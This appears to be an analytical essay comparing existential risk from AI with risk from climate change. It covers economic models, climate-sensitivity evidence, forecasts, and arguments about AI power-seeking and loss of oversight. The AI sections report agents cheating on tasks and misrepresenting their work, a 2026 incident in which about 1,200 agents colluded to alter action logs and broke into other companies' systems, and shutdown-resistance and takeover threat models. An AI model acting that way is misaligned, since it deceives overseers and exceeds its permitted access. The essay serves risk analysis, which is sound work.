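| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
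| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little because, with risk aversion of 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, the ceiling is 7 and the average American is already at 6. Infinite consumption would close that gap, which is one seventh of the ceiling, but ordinary growth would achieve half of the gain anyway once future years are discounted. Society should therefore accept an existential risk of at most one fourteenth, or 7.1%.

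Longer lives have no such ceiling. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones points out that these gains are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. That increase depends heavily on the alternative Jones chose, which is never adopting AI and never getting the medical advances. If society could get most of those advances a little later from safer systems, the right comparison would be with a delay, and the acceptable risk would be much lower. Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until safety research has reduced the danger.

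### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI will be developed and looks for the best level of spending on safety. He first notes that the United States gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

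Jones's model adds assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk, which is 1% and arises once, after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. Jones gives no weight to future generations and finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3%. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

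These percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. At Jones's own valuation, a typical person's remaining life after those ten years is worth about 120 years' consumption today, so lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about 0.4 years' GDP. The error appears to come from mismatched units, because the model treats spending as a share of a ten-year period but values lives in single years of consumption. If both are in the same units, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is the best level at a risk of 10%.

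The simulations have the same problem, and the recommendation Jones gave in an interview with Gilson (2026) probably does too. He said that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that a 1% probability of catastrophe is enough to justify economically large action.

Jones may still be right about that, because the correction doesn't change the value of removing the risk. At $10 million a life, eliminating a 1% risk is worth more than a year's GDP, or around 10% of GDP a year for a decade. The case for spending 1% of GDP depends on how much of the risk the spending would remove, which nobody has measured. Jones chose his effectiveness figure as a plausible middle value, not from evidence about safety research. In the baseline case, $310 billion removes only about a third of 1% of the total risk. It would be worth the money if it removed a full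 1%, and the first billions spent on a new problem often achieve more than later ones.

### The weight of future generations

The calculations so far have counted only people now alive. Jones also tries adding just one future generation, as large as the present one, with a newborn's life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples what is at stake and raises his estimate of the best spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the units corrected, the estimate rises from zero to about 2.7%. At a risk of 1%, counting the next generation can therefore make the difference between spending nothing and spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

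Counting future people changes how AI compares with climate change only if one risk is more permanent than the other. In a hypothetical example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction. Climate change has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, from which the survivors recover fully. Losses are measured as percentages of the value of everyone now alive.

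| Value of future people relative to present people | Expected loss from AI | Expected loss from climate change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.6% | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 11% | 1.6% | 6.9 |
| 1,000 times | 1,001% | 100.6% | 9.95 |

As the weight of the future grows, the ratio approaches ten, which is the ratio of the two chances of extinction. The recoverable disaster makes up most of the climate loss in the top row and almost none of it in the bottom row. If climate change had no chance of causing extinction, the ratio would instead grow without limit. It would be ten in every row if both risks consisted of extinction alone.

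Someone who ranks AI first because of future generations therefore assumes that humanity would recover from nearly all climate catastrophes. They must also assume that climate change would do little lasting harm, because a permanent 1% reduction in the well-being of everyone who will ever live is as bad, in expected value, as a 1% chance that humanity ends now. An irreversible rise in sea level could therefore matter a great deal if it left people permanently worse off.

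Giving more weight to the future can favour either caution or risk-taking with AI. In Jones's growth model with infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The value of the future in this model is roughly annual well-being divided by an effective discount rate, which includes mortality. When the future is discounted less, halving mortality cuts that rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. This makes the future eleven times as valuable, so a one-in-eleven chance of reaching it is nearly enough to justify the gamble. This result is better evidence of a problem with very low discount rates than a reason to take the gamble. It also assumes that people could never get the longer lives any other way.

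In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think that governments should not rely on this kind of argument at all. If the distant future outweighs everything else, it justifies demanding extreme sacrifices from people now alive to reduce existential risk slightly, and they argue that a democratic government cannot make policy on that basis. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which needs no special concern for the distant future, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This is a better foundation for public policy, but it depends more on the estimates, because a government that counts mainly its living citizens can't use trillions of future lives to make up for a tiny q or an ineffective programme.

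### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

In a thought experiment that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger without a weapon asks a passer-by for a wallet, and promises to use magic the next day to give a trillion people happy lives. The passer-by thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion. The stranger then raises the offer until its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet's contents. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth giving up earthly pleasures for. Philosophers use the word fanaticism for the principle that a large enough prize always outweighs a guaranteed benefit, however improbable the prize is.

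Some critics believe that concern about AI relies on this kind of reasoning. Nordhaus made the equivalent complaint about the dismal theorem with his asteroid example, and he supported it with examples of how societies actually behave. According to *Once In A Centillion Years* in Chicago Policy Review, physicists kept running particle colliders despite reporting a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and the US government was spending only $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. The chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about one in 100 million a year.

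Behaviour is weak evidence because societies may be neglecting the risk. If λ = 100, then by the formula for w, removing one year of that asteroid risk is worth a millionth of consumption. For an economy the size of the United States', that is roughly $31 million, more than $4 million but far from fanatical. As long as λ is moderate, a tiny probability justifies only a tiny payment. Fanaticism arises when the stakes can grow without limit. If the future were worth 100 million times as much as the present, λ would be 10 billion, and society should give up 99% of a year's consumption to remove the same one-in-100-million risk.

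The objection has little force when q is 0.1% or more, because the lives of people now alive justify spending 9% of consumption or more, provided the spending works. When q is one in a million, they justify only 0.01%, and anyone who wants to spend much more has to count the lives of future generations too. Far below that, the estimates become meaningless, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance that a policy prevents extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance that it causes extinction, for instance by delaying a technology that would have stopped a pandemic.

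One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore every probability below some threshold. Weitzman considered such thresholds arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below one also depends on how the risk is divided up. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 3.7 million per day, so a government that assessed risks daily and ignored any below one in a million would ignore it for the whole century. Limiting how much value can be at stake works better, because it stops small risks from dominating the calculation without setting any of them to zero. However, beyond some point each additional life saved must then count for less, which many people find hard to accept.

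The objection is harder to answer when it is applied to a single person. Suppose that 10,000 researchers together would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. On average, each of them would lower it by one in ten million, which sounds like a Pascal's mugging. With 8 billion people alive, that is still 800 expected deaths averted per researcher. Voting is similar, in that one ballot almost never decides an election but a million ballots often do. The comparison holds only if the joint effort would make a difference, so a researcher needs evidence for the 0.1 percentage points before dividing by 10,000.

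Critics who call the probability of an AI catastrophe minuscule, as Hattiangadi and colleagues do, would help the discussion by giving a number. If the probability is one in a million, people now alive should pay at most 0.01% of a year's consumption to remove the risk, but if it is one in a thousand, they should pay up to 9%.

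## How each risk could lead to an existential catastrophe

In the formula for willingness to pay, q stands for a chain of events. In the climate chain, people emit greenhouse gases, the planet warms, the warming damages food supplies, health and the places where people live, societies collapse, and in the worst case nobody survives. In the AI chain, companies build highly capable systems, some systems pursue goals that nobody intended, human oversight fails, and people cannot undo the failure. Every event in a chain has to happen, so neither chain can be more probable than its least probable event.

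Researchers have measured some of the steps by which climate change or advanced AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. For other steps, they rely on models, historical or geological precedents, or argument alone. Climate scientists have excellent measurements of the first steps but very little evidence about the last ones. AI researchers can measure what present systems do, but they have to rely on argument from a much earlier step.

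### From emissions to warming

Instruments record the first climate link, the yearly rise of carbon dioxide in the air. Future emissions depend on policy and technology, and the outlook has improved since Weitzman made his tail estimates in 2009. For much of the 2010s, many studies assumed that business as usual would follow a pathway to more than 4°C of warming by 2100. UNEP now projects 2.8°C, which is much closer to a middle pathway called SSP2-4.5. Coal use grew less than the old pathway assumed, and solar and wind power became cheap.

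The amount of warming depends on climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Measuring it directly would mean causing that doubling and waiting for centuries, so scientists infer it from the physics of feedbacks such as clouds, from the warming since the nineteenth century, and from much colder and warmer periods in the distant past.

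In 2020 Steven Sherwood, Mark Webb and colleagues combined these lines of evidence in one calculation. A value stayed probable only if it fitted all of them, which is more or less the procedure Nordhaus had urged on Weitzman. The team's summary, reposted by Skeptical Science, gives a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1°C and a 6–18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. The study helped the IPCC settle on a range of 2 to 5°C in 2021, according to Carbon Brief's *Ice-age analysis suggests worst-case global warming is less likely*. That range leaves about a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C, whereas the studies Weitzman used gave a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C.

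### The dispute over high sensitivity

James Hansen, the climatologist who warned the US Congress about global warming in 1988, thinks the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity is too low. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, he, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) put it at 4–5°C and are more than 99% certain that it is significantly above 3°C. Their main evidence comes from the last ice age. Scientists long believed that the planet was then about 4°C colder than in the present warm period, but newer reconstructions give 6 or 7°C. If the same changes in greenhouse gases and ice sheets produced a larger change in temperature, the climate must be more sensitive than scientists had thought.

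They also point to satellite records showing that the Earth has reflected less sunlight since 2000. Melting sea ice and cleaner air explain only a small part of the change, so they attribute most of it to clouds. If clouds neither added to warming nor reduced it, sensitivity would be about 2.4°C. The cloud response they infer raises it to at least 4°C.

*Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) accepts the new reconstructions but draws the opposite conclusion from them. Its new evidence comes from the Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, when carbon dioxide was near today's level and the planet was about 4.1°C warmer than before industrialization. Greenhouse gases, smaller ice sheets and different vegetation together added about 3.9 watts of heating per square metre. Dividing that by 4.1°C gives roughly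 1 extra watt per square metre lost to space for each degree of warming. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so the same response today would mean a sensitivity of about 4°C.

But the Pliocene warmed in an unusual pattern, with especially strong warming in the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean because Greenland and West Antarctica had less ice. This reduced the low clouds over those regions and let in more sunlight. Carbon dioxide alone heats the planet more evenly. Cooper and colleagues ran both patterns through five atmospheric models and found that, in today's kind of warming, the planet sheds about 0.37 watts more for each degree. Dividing four watts by 1.37 gives a sensitivity of 2.9°C. After adding the ice age and the other evidence, they reach a best estimate of 2.8°C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. A more cautious version widens the range to 2.3–4.6°C.

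The blogger justdean points out in *Climate Sensitivity* that Hansen's ice-age estimate leaves out this correction for patterns. The omission is serious because the huge ice sheets over North America distorted the pattern of cooling in much the same way.

Recent observations give Hansen some support, however. The Earth now absorbs more energy than it emits, and the difference is growing. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb, 2025) found that climate models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce this growth. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared 30 models with the size of the imbalance and found that those with sensitivities of 3 to 5°C matched it best.

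A climate sensitivity of 3 to 4°C is compatible with both the satellite studies and Cooper's range. The satellite evidence against low values is stronger than the evidence for values near 5°C. Hansen has forecast, as a public test, that 2026 will be the hottest year on record, but a single year with a strong El Niño is weak evidence about sensitivity.

### The 10% chance of 6°C, recalculated

In *Climate Shock*, Wagner and Weitzman reached their 10% estimate for eventual warming above 6°C by combining a range of sensitivities with an emissions path. That path led to greenhouse gases equivalent to about 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, or 1.33 doublings of the preindustrial level. Warming then exceeds 6°C if sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C (6/1.33). Sherwood's team put the chance of that at 6–18%, so better evidence on sensitivity, taken alone, had hardly changed the 10% estimate by 2020.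 That evidence mostly removed far more extreme values, such as a sensitivity of 10°C.

Lower emissions change the estimate more. The "4.5" in SSP2-4.5 refers to 4.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. At 4 watts per doubling of CO2, that is equivalent to 1.125 doublings, so warming would exceed 6°C only if climate sensitivity were above 5.3°C. The chance of this is a little under 5% on the IPCC's 2021 range and around 1% or less on Cooper's estimates. If Hansen is right, the central range for eventual warming on the same path would be 4.5 to 5.6°C, just short of 6°C.

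These figures assume that greenhouse gases stay at their 2100 level for centuries. Continued emissions would raise the chance of 6°C, and reaching net zero would lower it. The figures also leave out slow changes such as the loss of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which Cooper and colleagues warn could change the pattern of warming and set off some of the same feedbacks that heated the Pliocene.

Suppose the chance of passing 6°C is now 5%, and that one in a hundred such worlds ends in extinction. Then q falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and a society with a λ of 100 should pay about 5% of a year's consumption to remove the risk, down from 9%. If the chance of passing 6°C is 1%, it should pay about 1%. However, the one-in-a-hundred figure is invented. Scientists have narrowed climate sensitivity to within a factor of about two, but they have no comparable range for the chance that a much hotter world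 would destroy humanity.

### From warming to social collapse

Scientists can already measure some damage from climate change, such as deaths in heatwaves and crops lost to drought, but they use models to estimate the effects of higher temperatures. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated where heat and humidity would become so extreme that a person resting in the shade could not survive. Such places would begin to appear at about 7°C of global warming, and at 11–12°C they would include most of the areas where people now live. Later laboratory experiments suggest that the human body reaches its limit at lower heat and humidity, so both warming figures may be too high.

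John Halstead, a researcher on global risks, concluded in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) that warming is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly. Even several more degrees of warming would leave large regions cool enough for people and crops. Farm yields have risen for decades while the planet warmed, and most projections that allow for better seeds and farming methods show food production still rising in 2100. Halstead also relies on economic studies that add up losses from farming, hunger, heat deaths, outdoor work, energy use and flooding. They typically find that about 4°C of warming would cost the equivalent of 5–10% of output in 2100. If the economy grows by 2% a year until then, a 10% loss would leave people 3.9 times as rich as today instead of 4.3 times.

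*Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) names famine, extreme weather, conflict and infectious disease as the most likely causes of mass death. Its main concern is that one could set off another, a danger that adding up separate losses would miss. For example, a drought might ruin harvests in several exporting countries in the same year. Governments would ban exports to protect their own people, prices would jump, and unrest could bring down weak states or start wars over water and land.

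About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf. Kemp and colleagues estimate that with fairly high emissions and rapid population growth, this could rise to 2 billion by 2070, and the affected areas would include two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. They argue that researchers have studied warming above 3°C very little relative to how probable it is, but they do not claim that collapse is likely.

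Halstead's economic studies can't show whether climate change could set off a cascade of crises, because nearly all of them leave out war, mass migration and the failure of governments. Halstead reasonably replies that a cascade needs something to trigger it. If food production and incomes fall only a little, they add little to the risk of war, and countries have gone through terrible famines without causing their neighbours to collapse.

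That reply works well up to 3 or 4°C of warming, where the models still bear some relation to conditions people have experienced. It works less well at 6°C, where even estimates of the direct losses are mostly guesswork. Kemp and colleagues are right that more people should study this level of warming.

A collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to extinction or became permanent. Kemp and colleagues count a disaster that kills a quarter of humanity as a global catastrophe, but survivors could recover from that. Extinction would require every refuge to fail, including the cooler ones in Canada, Scandinavia, Siberia and Patagonia. A permanent collapse would require survivors never to rebuild, over thousands of years, despite having land, books and tools. Plants and large animals lived during the Pliocene, when the planet was 4°C warmer than before industrialization. That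 makes extinction at this temperature hard to believe, although the Pliocene is no precedent for farming or for warming within two centuries. It is more plausible that warming would contribute to another disaster, such as a nuclear war, or stop people from recovering from one.

### Building highly capable AI

The AI chain also starts with measurements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the paper that Hattiangadi and colleagues criticize, collects many of them. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert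 would need, has doubled about every three months.

If that trend continued, AI would be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and consider full automation a serious possibility, a more guarded view than the firm prediction their critics attribute to them.

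Whether progress would then speed itself up is a question for a model. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ here measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. (This λ has nothing to do with the value of survival.) Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E grows in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is smaller, progress slows down.

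In historical data on AI research, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with 40 months at a constant pace. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This result is fragile. Chan and colleagues use estimates of the ratio of λ to β for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1, which would mean no intelligence explosion. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power. If researchers need larger and larger experiments to improve larger systems, software alone cannot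 cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say that the evidence on this is mixed.

The path from advanced AI to existential catastrophe doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because slower progress could lead to the same systems. A faster pace would mainly leave less time to fix whatever goes wrong.

### Whether AI systems would seek power

AI systems already do things nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of tomato plants that looked dry, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, according to Chan and colleagues. In the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated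 and tried to alter the records of their actions.

None of these systems tried to take power from humanity. Researchers usually explain how such behaviour could lead to an existential catastrophe with an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them whatever its goal. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, companies will be able to build powerful systems that pursue goals, and will have strong reasons to do so. Safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Some of the unsafe systems will seek power over people, on a growing scale, until humanity has lost all power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

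*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that leading defences of this idea prove too little. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim that AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and finds no good argument for it.

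Small errors in a system's goals are not enough to cause an existential catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from what people want, but harmless. Thorstad accepts that the tomato and key experiments show real faults. But those agents were very simple, whereas language models have learned a great deal about human morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

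Thorstad also examines a mathematical theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, an agent can reach three final states, one of which is being shut down. If the three states are given random values, shutdown has the highest value only a third of the time. With a hundred states, this falls to 1% of the time. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that agents usually do better by keeping their options open, and conclude that such agents would tend to resist being shut down.

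Thorstad replies that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He adds that, by the same theorem, designers could replace the shutdown state with a large set of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, and most agents would then choose to enter that set and stay there. This sounds absurd because the number of available states is weak evidence of what an agent wants. Having many ways to harm an old lady and few ways to help her across the street does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Similarly, an AI system's goals are not chosen at random, because training shapes them.

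He is right about the theorem. But Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents, and the danger does not require a wide range. Carlsmith needs only some systems to seek power, and a company can run one model in millions of copies, so one badly trained model might be enough. (Fewer models also means fewer chances for one of them to go badly wrong, which helps Thorstad.)

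The chatbot's answer is also weak evidence. It shows that a model can recognize the right answer in a conversation, but not that the model will act on that answer after weeks of work on a task it cannot complete honestly. The models in the July incident could almost certainly have explained why people should not break into other companies' computers.

Thorstad allows that the argument might succeed with stronger assumptions about how companies build and train AI. The incident suggests one such assumption, since OpenAI had trained those models to be highly persistent. If companies reward systems for finishing long tasks at almost any cost, the systems may learn to treat limits set by humans as obstacles. This makes it easier to see how a dangerous system might arise, but leaving a test environment to finish an exercise is still far from taking permanent control of the world, and nobody has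 observed anything that closes that gap. Thorstad has shown that the case for this link is incomplete, which is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

### Losing oversight, and losing it for good

People can correct a badly behaved AI system as long as they notice what it is doing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI's work will become a problem much earlier than its difficulty, which used to be AI researchers' main worry. Anthropic predicts that human review will delay AI development if people can't check code as quickly as its models write it. A company in that position can slow down or check less, and competition gives it a reason to check less.

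Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the research may lose the skill to judge it. AI systems that help train their successors could also pass on faults to them. Companies can measure some of this, for instance by counting how much work people review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes such measures, but the companies publish only part of the data. AI may also improve oversight by checking other AI systems faster than people could, but nobody has yet shown that it can do this reliably.

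The last step is the least certain. To cause a loss of control, AI systems would need to plan over long periods, evade oversight, persuade people, obtain money and computing power, and carry out cyberattacks. Evidence for all these abilities is growing, but current systems do not have enough of them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

An AI system that escaped human control today would still depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories that people run. People could shut these down, though the disruption would be enormous. For the loss of control to be permanent, AI would have to spread too widely for anyone to find every copy, run that infrastructure without human help, or become so useful that nobody was willing to turn it off. Each is conceivable, but is supported by argument rather than observation. Thorstad also notes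 that losing some power to AI might fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

In one respect, the final step to existential catastrophe is easier to believe for AI than for climate change. Warming does not counter people's efforts to protect themselves, such as moving north or building a sea wall. A superintelligence with a reason to keep people from regaining control could anticipate their plans, and a remote refuge would offer little protection. If the earlier steps in the AI scenario happen, the final one therefore requires less bad luck than extinction through warming does. Most of the doubt about AI concerns whether those earlier steps will happen.

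### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system suddenly overpowers humanity. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years, until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. An accumulative catastrophe does not require any system to be superintelligent or seek power, so Thorstad's critique does not apply to it.

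Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fake images and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into ordinary household devices. Then a cyber attack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people distrust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society would have recovered from the same blackout, though it would have suffered badly.

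Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. In both cases the harm comes from many sources, and much of it appears long before any final collapse, so researchers can study it and governments can respond. A decisive catastrophe might come without such warning. Both processes also depend on connected societies failing together. A run of failed harvests caused by climate change could bring down a society weakened by AI. Climate change would then be a risk factor, something that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely.

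One weakness of the comparison is that AI's harms, such as fake videos and lost jobs, have no common unit, whereas carbon dioxide from every source adds to a single stock that scientists can measure. Societies also repair some of AI's damage as they go. Nobody can say how close the world is to Kasirzadeh's threshold, or whether a threshold exists.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted the whole world. But the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic, so Covid-19 also shows that a connected world can recover. The same gap between global disruption and permanent collapse weakens *Climate Endgame*. Anyone who rejects a climate catastrophe because survivors would rebuild should be just as sceptical about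 an accumulative AI catastrophe, and finding either one plausible is a good reason to worry about the other.

The table compares the climate chain with the decisive AI chain.

| Climate link | Evidence | AI link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions raise carbon dioxide | Measurement | Companies build highly capable systems | Measurement of present systems, extrapolation and models beyond them |
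| The planet warms strongly | Measurement, models and precedents from past climates | Some systems pursue unintended goals | Measurement of limited cases, argument for catastrophic ones |
| Food, health and habitability suffer | Measurement so far, models for higher temperatures | Oversight fails | Early measurements and one serious incident, otherwise argument |
| Societies collapse | Partial precedents and argument | People cannot regain control | Argument |
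| Nobody survives, or survivors never recover | Argument, with some precedents against it | Humanity dies out or permanently loses its say | Argument |

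## Forecasts and risk assessments that cover both

The last steps of both chains rest on argument, so nobody can calculate the probability of catastrophe, q, from observations. Researchers have instead asked people to estimate it. Most of these studies cover a single risk, and only a few use the same method for both climate change and AI.

### Ord's estimates of 2020

In the best-known estimates, from *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. On these figures, the risk from AI is a hundred times larger. Ord warned that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the risk from AI could be as little as 11 times or as much as 900 times the risk from climate change.

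The AI figure is based on the assumption that people will work hard on the problem. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, thinks the risk would probably be far above 10% if nobody tried to align AI.

Ord revisited his list in a 2024 talk. He thought the climate risk had fallen, because very high emissions looked less likely and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, but he did not publish new odds.

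### RAND's assessment of six hazards

The US Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote it at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. The law defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", according to *Global Existential Risks*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That definition excludes a future in which everyone survives but machines permanently make the decisions, an omission that matters more for AI than for climate change.

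RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates likelihoods only where its researchers thought this feasible, and it does not focus on probabilities. It compares the hazards in a chart of ovals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the chart with RAND's note that the position and size of each oval are qualitative. The assessment therefore gives no ratio between the risks from AI and climate change. Different specialists also wrote the chapters on the two risks.

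In its assessment, RAND found that overall global catastrophic risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade, while the risk from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets should stay constant. The growth must therefore come from the other four hazards, all of which people can make worse.

The later report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) also covers climate change and AI. But it considers AI only in military decision-making, so it can't be used to compare warming with a superintelligence that escapes control.

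### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts on subjects such as elections and the price of gold. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally reviewed other teams' forecasts. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

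Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall results. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, discusses the individual risks in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

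| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

Individual answers varied widely around these typical ones. Seven people put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the remaining answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

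The tournament had no question about how likely climate change was to cause human extinction. Its climate questions covered temperatures, solar and wind power, the cost of hydrogen, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The missing estimate can't be found by subtracting the superforecasters' figures for particular causes from their 1% total. Those figures add up to about half the total, but medians from separate questions need not sum to the overall median, and the remainder would include every other danger the superforecasters had in mind.

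Another group of superforecasters did answer a climate question in 2022, when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked them 22 questions for the Forethought Foundation. Ten specialists commented on their first answers. According to *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change*, the group saw a 1% chance that climate change would be a necessary, but not necessarily sufficient, cause of human extinction by 2100. Most of them could not see how it would wipe out humanity, though they thought billions of deaths were possible.

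### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests, and experts had given it 24.6%. One test was whether AI could perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by then at 2.3%.

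The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000.

The results give little reason to trust the experts' 3% for AI over the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

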